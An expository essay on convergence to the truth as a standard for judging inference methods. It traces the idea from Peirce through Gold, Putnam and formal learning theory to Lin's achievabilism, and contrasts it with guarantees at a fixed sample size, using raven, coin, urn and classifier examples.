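# Convergence to the Truth as a Standard for Judging Inference Methods

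## Inference methods, possible worlds and the idea of reaching the truth

An inference method is a rule that takes in data and either returns a hypothesis or suspends judgement. Convergence to the truth is a standard for judging methods by whether they would end up at the true hypothesis as data accumulate, in every world the user takes seriously, and then by how fast, how surely and how steadily they would get there. Statisticians know one version of the standard as consistency. Another version is the foundation of formal learning theory, a field that philosophers share with computer scientists. There are competing standards. Some theorists want a guarantee at a stated amount of data, Bayesians look at how the user's degrees of belief should respond to evidence, and others care only about the accuracy of the resulting predictions or beliefs.

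The idea goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who explained it with an example borrowed from the statistician Adolphe Quetelet. An ancient Greek who has never heard of tides comes to the shore of the Bay of Biscay and sees the sea rise every half-day. After a few risings the Greek guesses that this will go on forever, keeps watching to test the guess, and provisionally accepts it when the predictions come true. No number of risings entails the next one, but Peirce argued that the Greek is entitled to the conclusion because continuing to use the method that produced it must correct it if it is wrong. If the tide is ever going to skip a half-day, an observer who keeps watching will see it skip. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo quotes Peirce's general version in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (2005): the conclusion may be wrong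 at any stage, but "the further application of the same method must correct the error".

### The four parts of an empirical problem

Peirce's "must" stays loose until someone states what the question is, what the inquirer might observe, what the inquirer takes for granted and what counts as an error. Hanti Lin (2024), in *Unified Inductive Logic*, supplies one definition for all of this. An empirical problem is a quadruple (H, E, W, Loss):

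- H is the set of competing hypotheses, the possible answers to the inquirer's question.
- E is the set of finite data sequences e₁e₂…eₙ that the inquirer might come to have. They form a tree, in which each sequence branches into its possible continuations and no branch ever stops.
- W is the set of possible worlds that the inquirer's background assumptions allow. A possible world has the form w = (e₁e₂e₃…, other), where the first part is the endless data sequence that would come in and the second part holds whatever else bears on the question, such as which hypothesis is true or what chances generate the data. The endless sequences found in W are exactly the branches of E.
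- Loss is a function that gives each hypothesis h and world w a number Loss(h, w) ≥ 0, which measures how far h is from the truth in w. A true hypothesis has loss zero.

Lin also requires, for simplicity, that exactly one hypothesis have zero loss in each world.

An inference method is then a function M: E → H ∪ {?} that takes any finite data sequence and outputs either a hypothesis or the question mark, which stands for suspension of judgement. This definition uses only H and E. The other two parts, W and Loss, are used to evaluate the method, so the same function can be a good method for one problem and a poor one for another that differs only in its background assumptions.

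### Four problems

The first problem is whether all ravens are black. H is {Yes, No}, and an ornithologist examines ravens one at a time, writing 1 for a black one and 0 for any other. A sequence containing a 0 settles the answer as No. The sequence 111… does not by itself settle the answer, because a white raven might exist that she never examines. The raven problem assumes that she would eventually see a counterexample if there were one, so W leaves out the world (111…, No). Adding that world back gives what Lin calls the hard raven problem. The Greek's tide problem has the same structure as the raven problem. Loss is 0 for the true answer and 1 for the false one.

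The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, revised June 2026) describes two methods for this problem. The bold method outputs Yes as long as every raven so far has been black, and No from the first exception on. The sceptical method outputs only the question mark until the first exception, and No from then on.

In the second problem, an inquirer tosses a coin repeatedly and asks whether it is fair. H is {Fair, Unfair}, and the data are again sequences of 1s (heads) and 0s (tails). As is usual in statistics, the background assumption is that the tosses are independent and the coin's bias θ, its chance of heads, stays constant. A world has the form (e₁e₂e₃…, θ, P_θ), where P_θ is the probability function determined by θ. P_θ assigns probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ to each sequence of n tosses with k heads. Fair is true in worlds where θ = 0.5.

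This assumption is weak enough to allow a world in which a fair coin lands heads forever. Such a run has probability zero, but Peirce had already insisted that probability zero does not mean impossible, since a well-made pair of dice could conceivably turn up doublets at every throw. The same endless sequence, such as heads and tails in strict alternation, therefore occurs both in worlds where the coin is fair and in worlds where it is not. Unlike in the raven problem, the endless sequence never determines the answer, so any guarantee has to concern the chance of being right.

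The coin bias problem has the same coin, data and worlds, but the question is now what the coin's bias is. H is the interval from 0 to 1, and Loss(h, w) is |h − θ|, the distance between the guess and the true bias in w. A guess of 0.6 about a fair coin has loss 0.1. The definition includes a loss function because an answer to this question can be nearly right, so truth and falsity are no longer enough, as they were for Yes and No.

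The last problem comes from machine learning. Someone wants to sort objects into two categories, 0 and 1, by a feature that each object shows. A classifier is a function h that assigns a category to each feature, and H is some given set of classifiers. Each datum is an example, a pair (x, y) of a feature and the object's actual category. The worlds differ in the probability distribution D from which the examples come, independently of one another. The risk of a classifier is its probability of error on the next example:

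Risk(h, D) = D{(x, y) : h(x) ≠ y}.

The question is which classifier in H has the lowest risk. The loss of h is accordingly its excess risk, the amount by which its risk exceeds that of the best classifier in the set:

Loss(h, w) = Risk(h, D) − min Risk(h′, D), with the minimum taken over all h′ in H.

One of Lin's examples is telling whether a watermelon is tasty from the sound it makes when tapped. Suppose that out of every 100 melons, 40 sound hollow and are tasty, 10 sound hollow and are not, 20 sound dull and are tasty, and 30 sound dull and are not. The classifier "tasty if hollow" is wrong about 30 of them, a risk of 0.3. "Always tasty" has a risk of 0.4 and "never tasty" a risk of 0.6. If H contains all three, their excess risks are 0, 0.1 and 0.3. If H contains only the last two, "always tasty" has zero excess risk, although it is wrong about 40% of melons. Zero loss here means only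 that the classifier is the true answer to the question of which one in H is best. Two classifiers can also tie for the lowest risk, which violates Lin's requirement of a single true hypothesis.

### "In every possible world"

One stubborn method for the raven problem outputs Yes whatever it observes, even a white raven. If all ravens are black, it is always right, and someone who already knew the colour of every raven could judge it perfect. The ornithologist cannot, because she takes seriously worlds in which some raven is white, and in those worlds the method never reaches the truth.

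This is why the standard covers every world in W and not only the actual one. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, reads Peirce's "must" as a guarantee from the inquirer's own point of view, across all the worlds compatible with what the inquirer does not doubt. On this reading, Peirce had no interest in a method that merely happens to reach the truth. The ornithologist can check for such a guarantee before she has seen a single raven by working out what the method would output in each kind of world that her assumptions allow. The bold method passes because it outputs Yes from the start if all ravens are black, and otherwise switches permanently to No when a nonblack raven turns up.

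The guarantee holds only if the assumptions are true. If a white raven exists but would never show itself, the actual world is the one that W leaves out, and the bold method wrongly outputs Yes forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the generalisation then "at least gets the observations right", but it is still false. An inquirer could also secure a guarantee by assuming a great deal. If W includes only worlds in which a favourite hypothesis is true, the method that always outputs that hypothesis meets the standard without any data. Peirce's restriction to what the inquirer really does not doubt prevents this, but only for inquirers who are honest about their doubts.

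The verdict on a method can depend on W, the set of possible worlds, even when W was not chosen to favour any method. The standard example is Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds. Emeralds are grue(t) if those examined before time t are green and all the others are blue. If the only possibilities are that all emeralds are green or that all are grue(t) for some t, a method that outputs "all green" until a blue emerald appears will reach the truth in every world. A method that always bets on the colour changing at the next emerald will not, because it never outputs "all green", even if all emeralds are green. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Schulte and Chart have studied versions of the riddle with other sets of possible sequences, and that in some of these the same kind of analysis favours a grue hypothesis after a run of green emeralds.

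According to Lin, the endless data sequence 111… represents only a world in which all ravens are black, so that every raven observed would be black if the inquiry went on indefinitely. No observer has to live forever. The number of ravens can also be finite, since a 1 can record anything other than a counterexample. The assumption is that there is a fact about what further observation would show, including observation that nobody will ever carry out. Peirce accepted this. In a Lowell Lecture of 1903, which FromThePage's *MS 473-474 (1903)* (1903) transcribes from the manuscript, he held that induction refers to "the whole course of experience", of which all the experience anyone has had is an infinitesimal part.

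### Judging the method, not the conclusion

After a hundred black ravens, the bold method and the stubborn method both output Yes. They differ in what they would have output given other data, and this difference is what matters under a convergence standard. Peirce built this idea into his definition of inductive reasoning in the 1903 lecture. On his definition, an inductive conclusion is justified because it results from a method that would lead a persistent reasoner to the truth, and the conclusion itself need not be true, or even approximately true.

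Peirce wrote that the Greek's conclusion has the same degree of justification after a dozen trials as after one, or none at all. He also rejected the doctrine that past risings give the next one a definite probability. This sets him against the tradition of Rudolf Carnap, for whom inductive logic measures how strongly given premises support a given conclusion. On Carnap's approach, a hundred black ravens can support "all ravens are black" better than two do, whereas for Peirce the number of ravens does not affect the justification of this sort of inference.

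Peirce called the tide inference the weakest kind of inductive argument and named it the "Pooh-pooh argument". Nothing warns the reasoner before it fails, and when the unexpected comes, he wrote in the 1903 manuscript, it "comes with a bang". He thought estimating a proportion from a sample was much better, because its errors tend to shrink gradually as the sample grows. So Peirce, the first advocate of judging methods by where they lead, did not hold that every method that leads to the truth deserves equal trust along the way.

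### From Peirce to Gold, and the separate path of statistics

Peirce used two versions of the standard without explaining why. For the tides, he wanted the method to arrive at exactly the true answer. In his 1878 paper "The Probability of Induction", he considered estimating the proportion of white balls in an urn by drawing balls at random and replacing each one, and he wanted only a high probability of getting close to the true proportion. After Peirce, the two versions developed separately.

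Philosophers returned to the long run with Hans Reichenbach, who defended induction in 1938 by arguing that if the relative frequency of an event approaches a limit, someone who keeps projecting the frequency observed so far will approach that limit too. Peirce had already considered the case in which there is no limit, saying in 1903 that experience might fluctuate forever but that further instances would then reveal the fluctuation. Carnap replied to Reichenbach in 1945 that a norm for the long run leaves inquirers free to infer whatever they like in the short run, and this objection has troubled the tradition ever since.

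The mathematics came from logic. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, relaxed the notion of a decision procedure, a computation that halts with the correct yes or no for any input. He allowed the machine to "change its mind" any finite number of times, and there need be no way to tell which change is the last. Formally, a property P has such a procedure if there is a computable function f(x, y) whose values, as y grows, settle at 1 when x has P and at 0 when it does not. For example, no ordinary decision procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it ever halts. But a machine that prints "no", runs the program, and prints "yes" if the program halts will make at most one mistake on each program. This is the bold raven method with the answers swapped. Putnam concluded that in empirical inquiry, too, someone who always accepts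 the latest answer makes finitely many mistakes and is eventually right, but is never sure of being right.

E. Mark Gold reached similar ideas largely independently, and his paper "Limiting recursion" appeared directly before Putnam's in the March 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Two years later Gold applied the idea to learning a language. His abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, describes a learner who receives one unit of information at each moment and each time guesses which language, out of a specified class, the information comes from. The learner succeeds if from some moment on all the guesses are the same and correct. In a survey of the field that grew from this work, Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles note that Gold was partly motivated by the question of how children learn to speak.

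Gold's situation is an empirical problem in the sense defined above, with languages as hypotheses and sentences as data, and he proved that some problems of this kind have no solution. One example is a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one, when the learner sees only sentences that belong to the language being learned. An opponent can defeat any learner by repeating a few sentences of the infinite language until the learner guesses the finite language made up of just those, then adding a new sentence and repeating the process. The learner either changes its guess forever or at some stage fails to recognise a finite language.

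Philosophers, notably Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly, turned this work into a general theory of inquiry, which researchers are still developing. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026), for example, defines an agent's inductive reason to believe a proposition by whether the agent can decide it in the limit with as few changes of mind as possible.

Statistics got its version of the standard from Ronald Fisher, whose 1925 textbook popularised consistency, the requirement that an estimate be very probably close to the true value once the sample is large enough. It is unclear whether Peirce influenced any statistician of his time. Frequentist statisticians now treat consistency as the minimum requirement for a respectable method, and machine learning theorists require the same of classifiers, using excess risk to measure distance from the truth. For most of the century after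 Fisher's book, statistics and learning theory had little contact, and learning theory acquired a reputation for dealing only with a deterministic world. Lin argues that this reputation is mistaken, since all ravens could be black by chance as well as by law, and that the two fields differ because their problems allow guarantees of different strength.

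## The case for judging methods by convergence

If problems allow guarantees of different strength, a natural proposal is to hold each method to the strongest guarantee its problem allows. Lin calls this view achievabilist convergentism, or achievabilism. On this view, an inference method is justified only if it meets the highest achievable convergence standard for its problem, meaning the highest that at least one method meets. This is only a necessary condition, so a method can meet it and still be a poor one. Lin also states the thesis "pending a specification of the correct hierarchy" of standards, and has specified only part of that hierarchy.

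Putnam, Reichenbach's student, argued in 1963 that Carnap's inductive logic falls short because other methods detect regularities in a wider range of possible worlds. Kelly worked out which problems have a reliable solution, meaning a method that settles on the truth in every world the background assumptions allow. Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, added further aims, such as reaching the truth quickly, and ranked the resulting standards by how demanding they are. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, gives the general guideline that if some method attains an epistemic ideal, the best methods must attain it, and if none does, the inquirer should look for the next ideal down.

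Schulte offers this advice only to people with certain aims. Lin makes following it a condition of being justified in any empirical problem, which is a stronger claim and needs more support.

### The argument from dominance

A theorem of Schulte's gives some support to judging methods by convergence. One method dominates another with respect to convergence if it settles on the truth in every world where the other does, and in at least one more. Someone who wants the truth has an obvious reason to avoid a dominated method, and by Schulte's theorem the undominated methods are exactly the reliable ones.

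For the first half, no rival can succeed in more worlds than a method that succeeds in all of them. For the other half, suppose a method M fails on some endless data sequence s, and let h be the hypothesis that is true on s. Define a new method M′ that outputs h as long as the data agree with s, and whatever M would output after that. On s, M′ is right from the start. On any other sequence, the data eventually depart from s, and from then on M′ and M give the same outputs. So M′ succeeds wherever M does, and on s as well.

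The construction is less artificial than it looks. Let M be the sceptical raven method, which suspends judgement until a white raven appears, and let s be the sequence in which every raven is black. Then M′ is the bold method.

The argument has two limits. It assumes that the endless data sequence determines which hypothesis is true, which is false for hypotheses about a coin's bias. It also counts only whether a method reaches the truth, not when. For example, the bold method dominates a method that always outputs No, whatever the ravens look like. But if the first white raven is the thousandth, the method that always outputs No is right for the first 999 stages, while the bold method is wrong and has no evidence to correct it. An inquirer who is nearly sure that white ravens exist may care more about those stages than about the world in which there are none.

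### Three standards and their order

Write M(e₁…eₙ) for the output of M after n data, and P_w for the probability function that generates the data in world w, if there is one. Lin defines three basic standards:

- Nonstochastic identification: for every world w in W, there is a sample size N such that, for all n ≥ N, Loss(M(e₁…eₙ), w) = 0, where e₁…eₙ are the first n data in w.
- Stochastic identification: for every δ > 0 and every world w in W, there is a sample size N such that, for all n ≥ N, P_w[Loss(M(e₁…eₙ), w) = 0] > 1 − δ.
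- Stochastic approximation: for every ε > 0, every δ > 0 and every world w in W, there is a sample size N such that, for all n ≥ N, P_w[Loss(M(e₁…eₙ), w) < ε] > 1 − δ.

In plain words, the method ends up at exactly the truth, or it has a chance approaching one of being at exactly the truth, or it has a chance approaching one of being as close to the truth as anyone cares to specify. In all three definitions N comes after w, so the amount of data needed may differ from world to world. (Putting N first would give uniform convergence, which is harder to achieve.)

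Each definition matches a standard that some research community already uses. Nonstochastic identification is what formal learning theorists call identification in the limit. Stochastic identification covers the requirement in statistics that a test's chance of rejecting a true hypothesis go to zero and its chance of rejecting a false one go to one. It also covers consistency in model selection, where the task is to identify which of several statistical models generated the data. Stochastic approximation is what statisticians call the consistency of an estimator and machine learning theorists call the consistency of a learning algorithm.

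Stochastic identification implies stochastic approximation, because a loss of zero is smaller than any ε. Nonstochastic identification in turn implies stochastic identification. Lin shows this by adding probabilities to the worlds of the raven problem, which contain none. Suppose that an arbitrary probability function generates the colours of the ravens and that M achieves nonstochastic identification. Let Sₙ be the set of infinite sequences on which M holds the truth from stage n onward. These sets grow with n, and together they contain every sequence, because M succeeds on every one. By countable additivity, the probability of Sₙ must rise to one. For example, if each observed raven independently has a 1% chance of being white, the bold method is wrong after n ravens only if all n were black and a white one is still to come. The chance of that is 0.99ⁿ, about 37% after 100 ravens and under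 1% after 500.

### Ravens, the fair coin and the unknown bias

In the raven problem, the bold method meets the highest of the three standards, nonstochastic identification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Kelly's general condition for when this standard is achievable. A hypothesis is refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite amount of data will contradict it. With finitely or countably many competing hypotheses, nonstochastic identification is achievable exactly when each hypothesis is equivalent to a finite or countable list of refutable claims joined by "or".

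A method can converge to the truth even when the hypotheses aren't refutable. Suppose an ornithologist knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite sample contradicts either hypothesis, because any birds that don't fit it could be among the exceptions. But "all but finitely many are white" is equivalent to "at most 1 is black, or at most 2 are black, or at most 3 are black", and so on. If one of these claims is false, the ornithologist will eventually see enough black swans to refute it. The ornithologist can therefore put these claims and the corresponding ones for the other hypothesis into a single list, and always output the hypothesis to which the first unrefuted claim belongs. Since the first true claim is never refuted and every false claim ahead of it eventually is, this method settles on the true hypothesis.

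Nonstochastic identification is impossible in the fair coin problem, because a fair coin and an unfair one can produce the same endless sequence of tosses. A method gives the same outputs in both cases, so if it settles on the truth in one, it settles on a falsehood in the other. Nonstochastic identification is impossible for the same reason in the hard raven problem, in which a white raven might stay hidden forever.

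Lin proves that stochastic identification is achievable for the fair coin, using a rule that outputs Fair if the frequency of heads after n tosses is within n^(−1/4) of 0.5, and Unfair otherwise. The proof uses a version of Bernoulli's law of large numbers. If the coin's bias is θ, the chance that the frequency after n tosses lies within ε of θ is at least 1 − 1/(4nε²). Setting ε = n^(−1/4) makes this lower bound 1 − 1/(4√n). So a fair coin gets the verdict Fair with at least this probability, and the bound is 0.975 at 100 tosses and goes to one as n grows. If the coin is unfair, n^(−1/4) eventually falls below half the distance between θ and 0.5. From then on, a frequency within n^(−1/4) of θ is too far from 0.5 for the verdict Fair, so the chance of the correct verdict is again at least 1 − 1/(4√n).

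The wait can be long. Here is how the rule treats a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time.

| Tosses | Tolerance n^(−1/4) | Fair coin: chance of "Fair" is at least | 60% coin: chance of "Fair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.975 | almost 1 |
| 625 | 0.2 | 0.99 | almost 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.9975 | about 0.5 |
| 20,000 | 0.084 | 0.998 | almost 0 |

After 625 tosses of the 60% coin, which give about 375 heads and 250 tails, the rule still outputs Fair almost every time. Few people would call the coin fair on that evidence. The general guarantee in Lin's proof applies to this coin only after more than 160,000 tosses.

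The rule needs so many tosses because of its tolerance, which Lin presumably chose to keep the proof elementary. The tolerance has to shrink to zero, or the rule would never detect a small bias. It also has to shrink more slowly than the chance fluctuations in the frequency, which are of the order of 1/√n. A tolerance of √(ln n / n) does both. By Hoeffding's inequality, which is sharper, the rule then judges a fair coin Fair with probability at least 1 − 2/n², and it takes about 600 tosses instead of 10,000 before it calls a 60% coin fair only half the time. Both rules meet the same convergence standard, so the standard doesn't distinguish between them, even though one needs about sixteen times as much data as the other.

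The standard excludes the conventional test of a coin's fairness at the 5% significance level, which rejects fairness when the frequency of heads in n tosses is more than about 1/√n from 0.5. However many tosses there are, this test wrongly rejects about one fair coin in twenty, so its chance of being right about a fair coin stays near 95%. An achievabilist therefore has to say that someone who could keep collecting data should lower the significance level as the sample grows.

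In the coin bias problem, no method can achieve even stochastic identification, because there are too many hypotheses. The finite sequences of heads and tails can be put in a list, and a method gives one output per sequence, so its outputs can be listed too. But the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be listed, so every method leaves out some possible bias. If that is the true bias, the method has zero chance of outputting exactly the truth at any sample size. Stochastic approximation is achievable by outputting the observed frequency of heads. By Bernoulli's law, 50,000 tosses are enough for a 95% chance of being within 0.01 of the true bias.

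Lin's main argument for achievabilism is that it explains these differences between fields. Statisticians may do without nonstochastic identification because of how their textbooks and doctoral programmes work, but Lin argues that they are justified in doing so because their problems are too hard for it. Achievabilism likewise allows testing theory to require the exact truth and estimation theory to require only closeness. It replaces several separate assumptions with one principle, and it also accounts for Peirce's unexplained use of one standard for the tides and another for the urn.

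Achievabilism fits practice less closely than this suggests. The 5% test is one exception and classification is another. Suppose the candidates are just the three watermelon classifiers and, in each world considered, one of them is strictly best. If we choose the one with the fewest errors so far, the chance of picking exactly the best one approaches 1 as the data grow, so stochastic identification is achievable. Yet machine learning theorists ordinarily require only that the excess risk become small. Lin allows for this by calling consistency the minimum qualification for a learning algorithm and requiring more where more is achievable. But then achievabilism does more than justify the standards each field already has, and some of its further requirements are strange.

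### When the bias is a fraction

The clearest case is Peirce's urn. It contains a finite number of balls, so the proportion of white ones is a fraction. Lin therefore takes the hypotheses of this "white ball problem" to be the rational numbers between 0 and 1. The argument that there are more hypotheses than data sequences fails here, because the rationals can be listed by increasing denominator: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 and so on. One method outputs, after n draws, the first fraction on the list within n^(−1/4) of the observed frequency.

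The probability that this method outputs the exact true proportion approaches one as n grows. If the truth is the k-th fraction on the list, only finitely many fractions come before it, so the nearest of them is some positive distance d from the truth. As before, the observed frequency lies within n^(−1/4) of the truth with probability at least 1 − 1/(4√n). Once n^(−1/4) is less than d/2, any frequency that close to the truth is more than n^(−1/4) from every earlier fraction, so the method outputs the truth. This is the same method as for swans, except that it rules out fractions for being too far from the observed frequency instead of ruling out hypotheses that have been refuted.

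In the handbook article, Lin notes that a guarantee of exactly the true answer is too much to ask in the white ball problem. Lin then mentions the weaker aim of very probably getting exactly the true answer, but moves on to the still weaker aim of very probably getting close. Lin gives no reason for skipping the second aim, and since it is achievable, the inquirer should adopt it by Lin's own principle.

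The observed frequency does not identify the truth. If 3/5 of the balls are white, the chance that exactly 3/5 of the draws are white is about 8% after 100 draws and 0.8% after 10,000, and it is zero whenever the number of draws is not a multiple of five. Achievabilism and the three-step ranking together imply that estimating the proportion by the observed frequency is unjustified in the very problem for which Peirce recommended it.

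Cover (1973) proved a stronger result in *On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable*, which considers independent observations with an unknown mean and any countable list of special values. Cover's procedure puts an interval around the sample mean and finds the first value on the list that falls inside it. It accepts that value if it comes early enough on the list for the amount of data, and otherwise concludes that the mean is not special. With probability one, the procedure makes only finitely many mistakes, whether or not the mean is on the list, except for a set of unlisted means of total length zero. Kulkarni and Zeitouni (1990) simplified the construction and extended it to some sets of values that are too large to list.

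The listing method behaves oddly before it reaches the truth. Suppose again that the true proportion is 3/5. At 625 draws the method almost always outputs 1/2, the first fraction within 0.2 of the frequency. At 10,000 draws it outputs 1/2 about half the time and 2/3 the rest of the time. It then outputs 2/3 until about 50,000 draws, when the tolerance becomes narrow enough to exclude 2/3 and the method switches to 3/5. The observed frequency at 10,000 draws is within 0.01 of the truth about 96% of the time, so someone betting on the urn at that stage would do better to use the frequency.

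An achievabilist can accept the verdict and argue that it is less odd than it looks. If an urn is known to hold ten balls and 58 of 100 draws are white, the sensible estimate is that six of the ten balls are white, not 58% of them. The listing method extends this reasoning to an urn of unknown size. Scientists sometimes want exact values too. Cover's example is a remark from 1951 that the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's is very close to 6π⁵, or about 1836.118. The measured value when Cover wrote was 1836.109, give or take 0.011. Repeating that value would not help a physicist who asks whether the formula is the true one. Later measurements put the ratio near 1836.153, which rules the formula out. Cover read the procedure as a version of Occam's razor, in which one acts on the simplest explanation that fits unless it is too complex for the precision of the data.

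A second answer is that the method's worst behaviour comes from the tolerance n^(−1/4), as it did for the fair coin. With a tolerance of √(ln n / n), which is 0.03 at 10,000 draws, the method outputs exactly 3/5 almost every time when the true proportion is 3/5, so it is more accurate than the observed frequency. It still does badly for less simple fractions. If the true proportion is 617/1000, the method nearly always outputs 3/5 after 10,000 draws and misses by 0.017, while the frequency typically misses by about 0.004.

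No choice of tolerance removes this drawback. Suppose a coin has bias 1/2 + c/√n, where c is a fixed number. For large n, any result of n tosses that is nearly impossible for a fair coin is nearly impossible for this one too. So a method that almost always outputs 1/2 for a fair coin must almost always output 1/2 for this coin, and it misses by c/√n. This is true however large c is, once n is large enough. The observed frequency, by contrast, typically misses by no more than about 1/(2√n), whatever the bias. No method can therefore combine exact identification with a good bound on the worst error at each sample size.

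Stochastic identification is the logically stronger of Lin's two stochastic standards, since it implies stochastic approximation. But a method that meets it is not necessarily better all things considered, because it may do worse on something that neither standard covers. Achievabilism therefore needs the further premise that a logically stronger standard of convergence, when achievable, takes priority over such losses. Lin supports this premise by arguing that tethering one's opinions to the truth is so good that one ought to do it whenever one can. This is convincing for the ten-ball urn, but not for a gambler facing an urn of unknown size and a fixed number of draws.

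### Whether there is one highest standard

The proviso in Lin's thesis matters here. If the correct hierarchy contains more than the three basic standards, the highest achievable standard may be different, or there may be no single highest one.

The hierarchy is missing at least one step. Cover's guarantee, that with probability one a method makes only finitely many mistakes, lies between nonstochastic and stochastic identification. It is stronger than stochastic identification because a method's chance of error can go to zero while the method still makes mistakes forever, more and more rarely. The n^(−1/4) rule for the fair coin meets Cover's standard. So stochastic identification is the highest achievable standard for that problem only among the three that Lin lists, and Lin says that the list needs to grow.

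What is achievable also depends on which methods are allowed. Lin's inference methods are arbitrary functions, but people and machines can follow only computable ones. In *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Leshem (2026) showed that, in Cover's setting, a computable method can decide whether the mean is in a set A of rational numbers, with finitely many mistakes whenever the mean is rational, exactly when Putnam's kind of trial-and-error procedure can decide membership in A. If such a procedure exists, a computable method can use Cover's procedure to guess which rational the mean is and run the trial-and-error procedure on the current guess. Conversely, if a computable method exists, its successive verdicts on a constant stream q, q, q and so on are a trial-and-error procedure for whether q is in A. Suppose we number the computer programs and the rationals, and A contains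 the n-th rational exactly when the n-th program halts on every input. A noncomputable method can decide membership in this set in Cover's sense, but no computable method can. An achievabilist therefore has to choose whether to set the standard by what any method can achieve or by what a computable method can achieve, and the second seems the better choice if the standard is to guide anybody.

The harder problem is that standards can conflict. For the urn, the worst-case error bound and exact identification are each achievable, but no single method meets both. Schulte found a similar conflict between reaching the truth quickly and changing one's mind as little as possible. Suppose all emeralds are either green, or green until a known time t and blue afterwards. An inquirer who waits until t never has to retract, while one who guesses earlier will be right sooner if the guess is correct but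 must retract it if not. In such cases, Schulte concludes, "an inquirer must strike a subjective balance".

One repair is to require only that a method meet some achievable standard that has no stronger achievable standard above it. The inquirer with the emeralds could then wait or guess, and the owner of the urn could use either the frequency or the list. This makes achievabilism permissive, and it fails if the hierarchy of standards is rich enough. In the coin bias problem, the bias can be any real number from 0 to 1. For any countable set S of biases, there is a method that approximates the truth in every world and identifies it exactly whenever the true bias is in S. It outputs the first member of S within n^(−1/4) of the frequency, or the frequency itself if there is none. No method can be exact for more than countably many biases, so some bias is always left over, and adding it to S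 gives a stronger standard that is also achievable. If all these standards belonged to the hierarchy, no method could meet a highest one, and achievabilism would count every method for estimating a coin's bias as unjustified.

The defender's best reply is that standards of this sort do not belong in the hierarchy, because they favour the worlds someone has chosen to put in S, while a proper standard treats all the worlds in W alike. This reply restores the observed frequency in the coin bias problem but does not help with the urn, where the listing method is exact in every world the inquirer takes seriously. There an achievabilist must either give up the frequency, or add to the hierarchy a standard for the size of errors along the way and say how it ranks against exactness. Schulte would leave that ranking to the inquirer's aims. Lin can do the same, but a method would then be justified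 only relative to both the empirical problem and those aims.

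## The case for guarantees at a stated amount of data

A gambler who may draw only a fixed number of balls has a more basic objection to convergence. Lin's three standards guarantee success only after an amount of data that depends on which world is actual. The gambler doesn't know which world that is, and so cannot infer from the guarantee that the data in hand are enough. On a rival view, a standard is worth having only if it guarantees that, with a stated amount of data, the chance of a serious error is no higher than a stated bound, whatever the truth is. The Neyman–Pearson approach to testing hypotheses and statistical learning theory both reflect this view.

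### Rules for a sample of fixed size

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, agreed with the mathematician Joseph Bertrand that no test based on probability can by itself give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" towards hypotheses, so that people who follow the rules will not be wrong too often. One such rule rejects a hypothesis when some quantity calculated from the data exceeds a fixed limit, and it may be possible to prove that the rule rejects true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times. The "long run" in this argument consists of many uses of a rule, each on a limited sample and perhaps on unrelated questions, whereas in a convergence standard it is a single inquiry in which the data never stop.

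A rule can go wrong by rejecting a true hypothesis or by accepting a false one. Neyman and Pearson left the balance between these errors to the investigator, and compared it to Laplace's question of how many votes a court of judges should need to convict. The usual procedure caps the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis and then makes the chance of accepting a false one as small as possible. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin's chance of landing heads, its bias, is at most 0.5, and the sample is 100 tosses. The rule "reject at 59 heads or more" has at most a 4.4% chance of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true. When it is false, no other rule with that cap has a better chance of rejecting it, whatever the bias. That chance is about 62% if the bias is 0.6 but only about 7% if the bias is 0.51, so even the best rule with this cap nearly always misses a small bias.

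### One sample size for every world

Uniform convergence requires a single sample size to control every kind of error in every world. Lin defines its strictest version, for problems like the ravens, as the existence of a sample size N such that, in every world w in W, the method outputs the truth at every n ≥ N. When chances generate the data, the corresponding standard is a stronger form of stochastic approximation in which, for every ε > 0 and δ > 0, a single N must work in every world.

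No method achieves uniform convergence for the ravens. For any N, if the first N ravens are black, it is possible that all ravens are black and also possible that the next one is white. The method gives the same output after N ravens in both cases, so in at least one of them it fails to output the truth.

A uniform guarantee is also impossible for the question of whether a coin is fair, for a similar reason. For a fixed number of tosses, the chance of each result changes smoothly with the coin's bias, so a coin with a bias close enough to 0.5 behaves almost like a fair one. Over a million tosses, the chance of any verdict differs by less than one percentage point between a fair coin and a coin of bias 0.50001. A method that outputs Fair 95% of the time for a fair coin therefore also outputs Fair at least 94% of the time for the other coin. More tosses would distinguish these two coins, but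 for any number of tosses, some biased coins are too close to fair to detect reliably.

A uniform guarantee is possible again if there is a gap between the hypotheses. Suppose the inquirer knows that the coin is either fair or at least 0.1 away from fair, and outputs Fair exactly when the frequency of heads is within 0.05 of 0.5. In every remaining world, a wrong verdict requires the frequency to miss the true bias by at least 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most 2e^(−2n(0.05)²) = 2e^(−0.005n), which is at most 5% once n reaches ln(40)/0.005 ≈ 737.8, so 738 tosses are enough. The same calculation gives 73,778 tosses for a gap of 0.01 and more than seven million for a gap of 0.001. Similarly, if either every raven is black or each observed raven independently has at least a 1% chance of being white, the bold method has less than a 5% chance of error after 299 ravens.

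An inquirer who has no grounds for excluding a bias of 0.55 cannot honestly exclude it just to get a sample size. But she can ask instead what the coin's bias is. If an error of up to 0.05 does not matter to her, 738 tosses are enough for 95% confidence, whatever the bias is.

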